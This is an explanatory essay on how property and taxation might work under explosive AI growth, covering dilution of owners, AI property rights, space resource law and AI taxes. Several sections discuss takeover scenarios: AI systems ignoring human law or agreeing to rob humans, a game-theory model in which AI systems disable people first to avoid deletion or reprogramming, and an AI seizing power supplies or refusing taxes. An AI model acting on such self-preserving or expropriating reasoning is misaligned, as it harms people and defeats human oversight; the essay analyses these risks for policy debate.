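
In the discussion under the online essay *On owning galaxies*, one commenter thinks it would be very difficult for the head of an AI company to use its systems to take control. Developers train their systems to follow a written specification, and a chief executive who wanted the systems to obey him personally would have to change it without alarming the safety staff, the shareholders or the government. Several groups of safety researchers have left OpenAI over disagreements and founded competitors, which suggests that not all of its staff would cooperate. He would also need a large lead over every other company and country. If a wider group of officials and business leaders ended up in control instead, the commenter expects them to keep the system of money and property, because they would already be rich.

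Others in the discussion found this too reassuring. Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions, and each appointment could look harmless on its own. A whole company might also act against the rest of the world without hiding anything from its own staff. A new ruling group would not have to protect other shareholders just because its members own shares. Industrialists and officials have replaced older elites, and they could keep their own fortunes without preserving everyone else's.

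Secretly retraining a model is hard today, while people still do much of the work of building and checking AI systems. It would be easier if AI did that work.

### Dilution

Owners could also lose their position without anyone taking their property. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, so they seemed ideally placed to profit. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no revolution.

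Millidge gives several reasons. Land had been the main form of capital, but factories and railways now earned the highest returns. Landowners knew what land was worth to a farmer but not to a manufacturer, so they could not charge the manufacturer all he would have paid. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, which left outside investors with little to buy. Index funds likewise miss most start-ups today. Millidge expects AI systems to found and run many of the new firms, and to build up their own capital from the gains that human investors fail to capture.

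A simple formula shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that today's owners hold all the capital, and that newcomers capture a fraction *m* of the growth that those holdings would otherwise have enjoyed. When total capital has grown by a factor G, the original owners' share is

G^(−m)

The table applies this to a thousandfold increase in capital, which takes about 26 years at 30% growth and 234 years at 3%.

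| Fraction of growth going to newcomers | Original owners' share afterwards | Their wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933 |
| 10% | 50% | 501 |
| 25% | 18% | 178 |
| 50% | 3% | 32 |

Millidge argues that even a 1% leak would eventually dilute the original owners to nothing. In this model it would, but only after an extremely long time. He thinks the leak in the real economy is much larger, with established owners probably capturing less than half of new value. That would reduce their share to 3% or less by the time capital has grown a thousandfold.

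The owners would still be 32 times richer, and Millidge accepts that their lives might improve. Some commenters on his essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average leaves out the families that lost their land to revolution, war or reform.

The more important objection is that, unlike the industrialists, AI systems that reliably served their owners would have no ambitions of their own. One commenter wrote that the aristocrats would have kept their share if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. Trammell and Patel make a similar assumption when they predict that new fortunes will stop displacing old ones once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that somebody owns. AI systems would therefore dilute existing owners' shares only if they pursued their own goals or the law let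 them keep what they earned. Human founders could still dilute other human owners' shares as long as people start companies.

Greater wealth also does not protect people if scarcity pushes up the price of what they need even faster. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If an owner's wealth rose 32-fold while the price of land rose a hundredfold, she could afford only about a third as much land as before. She might struggle to keep her home even though her property claims still held.

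People might also remain the legal owners of the economy but no longer direct it. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and those with stakes in hundreds of firms rarely look closely at any one. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than any person can follow.

### AI systems that stop honouring human claims

Property owners would lose the most if AI systems became powerful enough to ignore human law and chose to do so. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, compares relying on legal title in that situation to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. A superintelligent system that did not care about people would have no reason to respect their property claims.

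In *Prefer law to values*, Robin Hanson (2009) argues that people should care more about whether future machines obey a shared law than about whether they have the right values. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she looks for low prices and neighbours who will not rob her, and has little reason to worry about their opinions. Hanson thinks that if vastly more capable machines applied the same law to people as to each other, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" in a world they no longer understood.

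That requires the machines to keep the law when they could profit by breaking it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay that takes up Hanson's claim, explains why they might do so even without being kind. Law works because those who hold a large majority of the power commit to defending anyone who is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a weak group must secretly persuade most of that majority to change sides at the same time, and risks punishment with each attempt. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier, so many of the robbers could expect to become victims later.

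Assadi applies the same reasoning to machines that have no use for human labour. A rough calculation shows when the fear of being next would deter them. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and AI systems that own the rest could take it without a fight. The theft would raise the AI systems' wealth from 1 − *h* to 1, but it would also add a probability *p* that they later lost everything to someone else. On average they would gain only if

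p < h

The added risk would have to reach 50% to deter the theft if people owned half of all wealth, but only 1% if they owned 1%. Dilution would therefore make human property safer in this respect, because there would be less to steal. The most dangerous time would be when machines already held most of the power but people still held much of the wealth.

Assadi names three conditions under which his argument fails. A single AI system might become stronger than everyone else combined and so have nobody to fear. AI systems might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep peace among themselves. Or they might settle on a rule that only AI systems can own property. This last possibility is the main weakness in the case for relying on law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that, with such a clear dividing line, each machine could expect the others to join in,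 and they could treat robbing humans as a special case that threatened no one else. thezvi expects this to happen if people do not lose their wealth quickly enough by other means, and notes that powerful groups have often robbed wealthy but powerless ones while respecting each other's property.

Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, software-driven leap in AI at 5% to 10% and expects a gradual transition, with people and machines working in the same firms and under the same laws. Forethought gave rough odds of about 50% that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress. Much of the disagreement about whether law would protect human owners stems from that difference.

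He also argues that conquerors have taken less than people suppose. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He considers the American seizure of Cherokee land a mistake, because it broke treaties and made other tribes less willing to negotiate. He accepts Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation served the conquerors, and attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system or authority to negotiate with. These examples offer human owners only limited reassurance, because the Indian princes lost much of their power long before they lost their land, and the gap between people and superintelligent machines could be wider than the one in Tasmania. Partial expropriation, which Assadi also discussed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), could still take most of what people own.

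His remedy is to give AI systems property of their own, so that they would lose by overthrowing the law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They argue that present law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. thezvi objects that AI systems with property rights would earn the highest returns and end up with nearly all the capital, even if they never took anything from a human owner.

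## Who could own what is new: AI systems and resources in space

Explosive growth would add to what people already own and also create wealth that has no settled owner. AI workers could earn most of the world's income, and the law would have to settle whether those earnings belonged to the systems or to whoever built them. Industry in space could use sunlight and minerals that nobody owns now. The first allocation of this wealth would matter for a long time, because the first owners' assets could grow along with the economy. Governments could redistribute those assets later, but they would have to take them from owners who might by then be very powerful.

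### AI systems under present law

An AI system cannot own anything today. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that American law treats it as its owner's property, with no rights or duties of its own. The owner may copy, alter or delete it, and keeps whatever it earns.

Recent laws and court rulings have mostly confirmed this. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would also expressly bar them from owning property or serving as company directors. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler could not register a copyright in a picture whose only listed author was his AI system. The court reasoned in part that copyright belongs to the author from the start, so the author must be able to own property. The Supreme Court declined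 to hear his appeal in March 2026. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the European Union never created it.

Companies can own property, however, and a company may let an AI system make its decisions. Since 2021 Wyoming has allowed certain companies to hand their management to software. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that a founder could write a company agreement that binds the firm to a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving no human member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that remains without members. A trust could also pay for a system's upkeep, but a human or corporate trustee would hold the money.

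AI systems may therefore control a great deal of wealth before they can own any. If an AI system runs a company for human shareholders, the profits are theirs. If the company has no human owners, the profits accumulate and serve whatever goals the system has.

### Why property might make AI systems cooperate

To protect people, Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They consider systems whose goals partly conflict with their owners' and that could win a fight with humanity but might not. The owner of such a system would gain by reprogramming or deleting it. The system, expecting this, would gain by disabling people first.

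The table shows their payoffs under present law and after AI systems receive the right to trade. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| People | AI systems | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with a right to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Attack | Hold back | People 5,000, AI systems 0 | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| Hold back | Attack | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | People 0, AI systems 5,000 |
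| Hold back | Hold back | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would control the courts. Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than it could by attacking.

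This requires patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.06% less to the parties than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000, no more than a successful attack. With one trade a day, that means discounting the future by about 20% a year. Interest rates could easily exceed that in an economy growing at 30%, although the gains from each trade would presumably grow too.

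Trade also leaves mutual attack as a possible outcome, since neither side wants to hold back if it expects the other to strike. If lasting trade is worth V to each side, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the other side also holds back exceeds

1000 / (V − 4000)

The chance needed is 17% if V is 10,000, 50% if V is 6,000, and 91% if V is 5,100. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict would remain possible, but they argue that granting the rights would itself show AI systems that people meant to cooperate.

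A law against deleting AI systems would be a less radical remedy, but they think it would often fail because it only moves value from one side to the other. In their model, exploited AI systems will obey only if obedience brings them more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone only if people keep more than 3,000. Meeting both conditions takes more than 4,000 in total, so if an unopposed attack yields just 3,999, there is too little to satisfy both sides.

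Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, since a system could copy itself almost instantly. They would also attach duties to ownership, such as disclosing information to regulators and not buying weapons or political influence.

The peace would last only as long as people had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less capable than yourself. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour is better off paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI system short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work.

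The principle fails if people consume the resource that the AI system lacks. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Chips may well be the bottleneck early in an explosion, but energy could become the bottleneck within a few decades as waste heat builds up on Earth. Trade might therefore stop protecting people when AI systems are strongest.

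Guive Assadi's case for AI property relies on a shared legal system instead of trade, so it does not have this weakness. On the AXRP podcast, he proposed that AI systems should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. He contrasted this with Salib and Goldstein's picture, in which AI systems still want to employ people.

Another argument for these rights is economic. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares AI labour under present law to slavery and serfdom, and cites research showing that economies built on unfree labour grow more slowly. The comparison may not hold, because serfs had little reason to work well for a lord who took the harvest, whereas developers try to train AI systems to want to do their tasks. If that training works, AI systems would not lack the motivation to work well, as serfs did.

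### Whether AI owners would outgrow human ones

The obvious danger of letting AI systems own property is that they would grow rich enough to dominate people. Salib and Goldstein reply that wealth alone would not make war worthwhile. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each of them more than that. They argue that only an extraordinarily powerful AI system could fight with almost no losses and have nothing to gain from trade.

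This argument addresses the fear of war, but people's share of resources could still shrink. If AI systems had a 95% chance of winning the same war, they could expect 76% of resources from fighting and people could expect 4%. Any settlement that left people with between 4% and 24% would then keep the peace. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls such an outcome "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humanity loses much of its relative wealth and influence without violence.

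AI systems could come to own a large share of wealth by saving more of their returns than people do, and the return on capital affects how quickly this happens. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest 95% of their returns, while people reinvest 70%. AI systems will then own half of all wealth after about 380 years if capital earns 5% a year, or after about 76 years if it earns 30%.

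A thousand copies of an AI worker would earn less than a thousand times its original wage, because they would compete for the same work. If anyone could copy an AI worker freely, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of the chips and electricity it ran on, and the income would go to whoever owned the hardware. A ban on copying, which Salib and Goldstein favour for safety, could make individual AI systems richer by keeping AI workers scarce and so raising what each could save. People's share of wealth would then depend heavily on whether AI systems could buy chips and power stations.

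Copying would be a greater problem for voting, because a rule of one vote per AI system would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems may come to deserve moral consideration, and they discuss wages, property and protection from torture as possible rights. Such rights could reduce an AI system's reasons to deceive people, but they could also speed up the loss of human influence. The two do not settle on a particular set of rights, but they want people to begin designing the institutions before commercial interests decide the matter, since owners would profit from AI systems trained to deny having interests of their own.

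Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in 2025 that companies should instead avoid building AI that seems conscious, partly because people would demand rights for it. His approach would keep ownership simple but would not help with the systems that concern Salib and Goldstein, which are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they feel anything.

### What space law leaves open

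Ownership is even less settled beyond the Earth. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars countries from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, occupying them or any other means. But Article I leaves every country free to use space, and Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do there. Lawyers disagree about whether mining an asteroid counts as permitted use or forbidden appropriation.

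The United States adopted the first reading. A 2015 law entitles American citizens, including companies, to own and sell the resources they extract in space, though the country claims no territory there. The principle resembles fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with Article II. They provide for temporary "safety zones" around a country's operations, where other countries are expected to coordinate their activities with it. About 60 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not.

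These rules cover extracted ore much better than the place it came from. Gregory Nemitz, an American who had registered a claim to the asteroid Eros, sent NASA a $20 parking bill after one of its probes landed there in 2001. The courts found that he had no property right to enforce. But if a company may keep whatever it digs up, it could in principle mine and keep an entire asteroid without first owning it.

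The rules fit sunlight even less well. The 2015 law concerns resources found in place, such as water and minerals. A company with solar collectors in space would own the collectors and could use the electricity. With enough collectors in the best positions, it could block the light from everyone farther out without claiming any territory.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates satellites' radio frequencies and the orbits they use, largely in the order in which countries apply. In 1988 Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 orbital positions above the equator. After protests it settled for six, which it leased to foreign operators. The system exists to prevent radio interference and was not designed to divide up the space around the Sun.

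If the Sun's whole output were divided equally, each person would get about 2,300 times the energy that all of humanity uses now. If the first arrivals kept 99.9% and everyone shared the rest equally, each person would still get more than twice what humanity uses now. Much of that energy could never be used on Earth because of the waste heat, but it could run computers and factories elsewhere. A very small guaranteed share could therefore make everyone rich in absolute terms, while leaving almost everything to those who arrived first.

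### How to divide what nobody owns

Even a short lead in a race to capture sunlight could give a country most of it. Suppose two countries each double the sunlight they capture every year and one starts two years earlier. When they have taken all of it, the leader will hold 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country could dominate the others this way without attacking them or even making them poorer. They compare this to Russia's expansion across Asia, which still supports its power. (Russia's territory grew about eightfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, not 50-fold as they write.) They also suspect that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

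The main alternatives differ in who gains and in how much they encourage racing.

| Rule | Who gains at first | Incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | Whoever has the rockets and robots earliest | Strong |
| Auction | Whoever receives the proceeds, and bidders who pay less than the resource is worth | Weak, because money decides instead of speed |
| Equal shares | Everyone who receives a share | Weak, if others enforce the shares |
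| Common heritage | The countries that share the revenue, if there is any | Weak, until a major power ignores the rule |

First possession needs no world authority and rewards people who actually develop something, but rivals may waste a resource's value on racing to claim it. Suppose an asteroid would yield $10 billion for $2 billion of ordinary mining costs, leaving $8 billion of rent, and four companies have equal chances of reaching it first. Each could rationally spend up to $2 billion on getting there sooner, so together they could use up all the rent.

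An auction turns that rent into public revenue. The American government's experience with radio frequencies shows how much the method of allocation can matter. In the 1980s it gave away many mobile-telephone licences by lottery and received about 400,000 applications. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The government began auctioning licences in 1994 and has since raised more than $200 billion. The auctions had failures too. NextWave won licences with bids of $4.7 billion, went bankrupt in 1998 and left the frequencies unused for years while it fought the government over them.

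Selling space resources would be harder. No country has title to them under Article II, so governments would first have to agree on a seller and on how to stop anyone from taking resources without paying. An early sale would also raise little. If investors require 30% a year, the right to collect $1 trillion a year forever, starting in 30 years, is worth about $1.3 billion today. By the time the income began, the same right would be worth $3.3 trillion. Leases or royalties would therefore protect the public much better than a permanent sale.

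With equal shares, every person would receive a tradable claim, and a company would have to buy or rent enough claims before building. This would spread the first gains most widely, and as with an auction, arriving early would not give a company ownership. But poor households might sell at once for the low price just described. If the shares went to countries instead, the gains might not reach the public either. Tonga's orbital positions, for example, mainly benefited a private company controlled by the king's daughter.

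Common heritage means that an international body manages a resource for everyone. The deep seabed is the main precedent. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, the International Seabed Authority controls mining beyond national waters. A company from a rich country generally has to survey an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority can then reserve half of it for developing countries. The original convention also limited production and required companies to share technology. The United States and other industrial countries rejected these terms. A 1994 agreement removed most of them, but the United States still has not joined the convention.

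By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts and no permit for commercial mining, so there were no mining profits to share. Low metal prices and environmental objections explain much of this, and the rule did help prevent a scramble for decades. The rule's weakness became clear in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a separate American law, and The Metals Company applied for one within days. The Moon Agreement of 1979 likewise declares lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

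MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules for space well before anyone can exploit its resources on a large scale. If seizing those resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. An early agreement may also be easier to reach, because a country that doesn't yet know whether it will be ahead has reason to want a guaranteed share.

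In 2020, however, President Trump signed an order rejecting the Moon Agreement and the idea that space is a global commons, on the grounds that companies need secure rights before they will invest. The history of seabed mining also gives some reason to wait before writing rules for space, since negotiators in 1982 wrote detailed rules for an industry that did not yet exist and had to discard many of them 12 years later. An early agreement limited to temporary claims and a minimum share for everyone would leave less to discard. Even that might not bind a country with a large lead, which could withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty itself with a year's notice.

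## Tax theory: what can be taxed when labour earns little

Even if governments divided new resources fairly at the start, they would need taxes to redistribute income later, and today's taxes fall mostly on wages and household spending. To replace them, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour consumption taxes while machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Once AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, Korinek and Lockwood favour a tax on those systems' capital. Trammell and Patel want taxes on capital and inheritances, with rates that rise with wealth. Much of the disagreement is about what the taxes should achieve.

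### The most a wage tax can raise

A tax on wages cannot raise more than the total of all wages, and it raises less than that because people work fewer hours when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood combine the two limits in a formula for the revenue at the most lucrative tax rate:

revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here, unlike in earlier sections, α is the capital share of income and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people cut their hours when their take-home wage falls by 1%. The table shows the results when ε is 0.5.

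| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

All US taxes raise about 25% of GDP. By this formula, a wage tax could no longer raise that much once the capital share passed 71%, even at a rate of nearly 90%.

The ceiling applies to revenue as a share of output, so total revenue could still grow. If output rose tenfold while the capital share went from 40% to 90%, the largest possible revenue would roughly double. But workers would pay all of it, at a tax rate of 95%, even though capital owners would receive 90% of the income.

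### Why a consumption tax reaches existing wealth

People pay for consumption out of wages, existing wealth and government transfers, so a tax on all consumption reaches wealth as well as wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages combined with a one-time tax of t/(1 + t) on the capital that exists when the consumption tax begins.

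Suppose a woman has $400,000 in savings and expects future wages worth $600,000 today, so she can buy $1 million worth of goods. If the government adds a 25% tax to all prices, she can buy only $800,000 worth. She would be equally well off if the government instead took 20% of her savings at once and 20% of every pay packet. The difference is in the timing, because the one-time tax on savings gives the government much of the money immediately, and it has to save that money for later years.

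A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction of a saver's money whether she spends it now or in 20 years. A tax on capital income takes a larger share the longer she waits. At a 5% return, a 30% tax reduces what she can buy after 20 years by 25%. At a 30% return, it reduces it by 76%, because the tax applies to a much larger yearly gain. Explosive growth would therefore make a capital income tax far more distorting than it is today.

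For this reason, taxing the normal return to capital is worse in the model than taxing consumption. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government could replace any such tax with a higher consumption tax, adjust the wage tax to match, and leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely, that people's relative earning power never changes, and that everyone's saving responds to returns in the same proportion. If people could not borrow, some might lose from the change. Other specialists disagree with this conclusion, including Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who recommended in 2011 that governments tax capital income without exempting the normal return.

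If labour earned nothing, a consumption tax would not discourage work either. The government could raise the rate as high as it liked and share the revenue equally. If two households owned enough capital to consume $1.9 million and $100,000 a year, and total consumption stayed the same, a high enough rate would bring each household's consumption close to $1 million.

| Tax added to prices | Richer household consumes | Poorer household consumes |
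|---|---|---|
| None | $1,900,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $1,720,000 | $280,000 |
| 100% | $1,450,000 | $550,000 |
| 900% | $1,090,000 | $910,000 |

No country has tried a tax close to the 900% in the bottom row. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, reports that no country has a value-added tax (VAT), the most common broad tax on consumption, above 28%. With a 900% tax, a meal that cost $100 to provide would sell for $1,000, giving cooks and diners a very strong incentive to trade in secret. Honest households would also change how they lived. For example, Korinek and Lockwood suggest that people might wash dishes by hand because the tax had made dishwashers expensive.

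They therefore also consider a capped consumption tax, and find that the government should then tax capital income as well. The harm from a tax rises roughly with the square of its rate, so a 1% tax does about a hundredth of the harm of a 10% tax but raises about a tenth as much revenue. A small tax on capital income can therefore redistribute a useful amount with little harm. The government might also tax goods at different rates, for instance by taxing products that people use alongside things it cannot tax. Most economists reject such complications today because the main harm from taxes is that they discourage work.

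*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the usual objection that consumption taxes are regressive, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. The government can more than offset this by how it spends the revenue. Hemel cites an estimate that a 10% American VAT, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would raise the after-tax income of the poorest fifth by 16.9% and reduce that of the richest fifth by 4.7%.

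A more serious problem is that explosive growth may leave little consumption to tax. In the earlier manufacturing example, an economy with today's equipment had to reinvest 83% of its output to grow by 30% a year. The government could divide the remaining 17% equally, but it could not raise total consumption without slowing growth.

### Harvesting AI capital

A consumption tax raises nothing from income that nobody consumes. Such income could become a large share of all income if a few owners had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems accumulated resources for their own ends. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, spends some of the output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People's only income is what the state takes from the entity.

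The state's problem resembles a forester's, since cutting more wood now leaves a smaller forest for later. Suppose it takes a fraction τ of the capital every year and people consume the proceeds. If the benefit of consumption is its logarithm, and people value each year's benefit at β times that of the year before, the total benefit over all years is

ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + terms that do not depend on τ

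The first term is the gain from taking a larger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is highest when

τ = 1 − β

which means that the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future. Economists often put this at about 4% a year. A more patient society would take less and let the capital grow faster.

For example, suppose AI capital worth $100 trillion would grow by 30% a year without a tax. A 4% tax would raise $5.2 trillion in the first year and leave the capital growing at about 25%. A 20% tax would raise $26 trillion but reduce growth to 4%. After about nine years, the 4% tax would raise more each year than the 20% tax, and after 20 years it would raise nearly eight times as much. Since the tax applies to the whole stock of capital, even the 4% rate would take about 17% of each year's growth.

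The 4% result depends on assuming logarithmic utility. If the value of extra consumption fell faster than this as people grew richer, they should consume more now, because future generations would be rich anyway. With one standard set of parameter values and 20% growth, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is about 11%. The same formula gives 14% for 30% growth.

In the logarithmic model, the AI entity spends the same share of output on its own goals whatever the tax rate, and it always pays the tax. The assumption that it always pays is harder to accept, because an entity that owned the whole economy might be powerful enough to refuse. The calculation of the best rate would then be useless. The result is more practical for an AI system that a government or charity already controls, because its operators could spend 4% of its capital on people each year and reinvest the rest.

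### Tokens, data centres and robots

Politicians have proposed several taxes aimed directly at AI. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by whether they fall on final use or on investment and other inputs to production.

| Tax | What it falls on | When it makes sense in their analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, robot services or digital services that households buy | Final use | While people are the main consumers |
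| Tokens that firms use | An input to production | Generally never; firms should be exempt |
| Computing hardware | Investment | Mainly once AI systems own much of the capital |
| Robots | Investment | Mainly once AI systems own much of the capital |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes or generates. Suppose a bakery can plan its deliveries with $90 worth of AI or by another method that costs $95. A 10% tax on all tokens raises the cost of AI to $99, so the bakery switches to the other method. The switch wastes $5, and the government collects nothing. A VAT avoids this because firms can reclaim the tax on their inputs.

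Congressman Greg Casar proposed a token tax in May 2026 to pay for a public jobs programme, as reported in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. He argued that revenue would rise automatically if AI use and layoffs grew together, even before AI companies made a profit. But layoffs come from firms' use of AI, so a tax whose revenue rose with layoffs would have to fall on business inputs.

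Preserving jobs may justify some of that waste. If the bakery's other method is employing a human planner, the tax keeps her employed. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxes on labour-replacing technology can encourage inventors to develop tools that make workers more productive, though this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Both arguments concern the transition to full automation and give little support to such taxes afterwards.

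Data centres are the most likely target in the United States. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego for a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue, and a draft by Senator Ron Wyden that does not set a rate. Because a tax on gross revenue allows no deduction for costs, a data centre that took in $100 million and spent $95 million would owe $10 million, twice its profit.

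Several proposals would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of data-centre equipment in the year they buy it. That deduction effectively exempts the normal return from a tax on profits. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the normal return is 6%, and a company spends $100 on chips. It saves $30 in tax at once. If the chips bring in $106 a year later, it pays $31.80, which is the $30 plus 6% interest, so the tax has cost it nothing. If they bring in $150, it pays $45, and the state's gain comes entirely from rent. The deduction has this effect only if the government shares losses as well as profits and companies can't also deduct the interest on their loans.

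Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports an estimate that a narrower proposal, ending the immediate deduction for AI data centres, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That averages about 0.01% of American GDP a year, far too little to replace taxes on wages.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax that rises with a data centre's energy use, as Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Korinek and Lockwood's framework would support this tax to the extent that data centres cause pollution or other costs they do not pay for. Warren also objects that the tax code favours buying equipment over hiring people. Replacing wage taxes with a consumption tax could correct this without making equipment more expensive.

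### Spreading consumption or spreading ownership

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in an AK economy, but they argue that it would still allow capital to become completely concentrated. In the example of the two households, a 900% tax makes their consumption nearly equal, but the richer one still owns 95% of the capital and can decide what the factories produce and which news organisations to buy. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, this concentration does no harm because only consumption counts.

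Trammell and Patel argue that if only consumption mattered, the state might as well own all the capital and share the output. They also want to spread power, so they favour a tax whose future cost is a larger fraction of wealth for richer people.

Such a tax would have to be much heavier when growth is fast. In the earlier example of two owners earning 30% a year, the thriftier one's wealth grew by 27% a year and the other's by 18%. To stop the gap from widening, the government would have to tax the thriftier owner's wealth each year at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than the other's. At a 5% return, with the same saving habits, the difference would be 1.4 points. For comparison, Senator Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign proposed a wealth tax with a top rate of 8%, on wealth above $10 billion.

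Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would do more damage in an automated economy than it does now, because growth would depend on saving. If the tax reduced growth from 30% to 28% a year, the economy would be about 27% smaller after 20 years than without the tax, though still nearly 140 times its original size. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks concentrated ownership is.

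A progressive tax on consumption could in theory have much the same effect as one on capital, since people invest to consume eventually. But rich people could postpone spending until a government lowered the rate, keeping their capital in the meantime. Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, much as American law requires of foundations. This would stop the wealth of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's.

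Some researchers think taxes on large inheritances would discourage saving less than other capital taxes. Most people care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The government could use the revenue to add to small inheritances or give every newborn some capital.

An inheritance tax, however, would act slowly. A fortune growing at 5% a year would take about ten years to recover from a 40% tax, but one growing at 30% would recover in less than two. If a family paid the tax once every 30 years, it would barely slow the growth of the second fortune. Longer lives would make the payments even less frequent. An inheritance tax could help give young people a start, but it could not limit the concentration of wealth on its own.

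### Capital that can leave

A country that taxed capital heavily might lose it as owners reinvested elsewhere. Suppose the investor in the earlier example, who has capital in two countries, stops reinvesting in the one with the higher tax and lets her capital in the other grow. At a 5% return, her capital in the lower-tax country doubles in 14 years. At the 100% return that Trammell and Patel use as an example, it doubles in one year.

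Depreciation would speed this up. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. If owners stopped replacing them, a country would lose about half the value of its chips in two years. Automated factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so owners could build them almost anywhere with energy and materials, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

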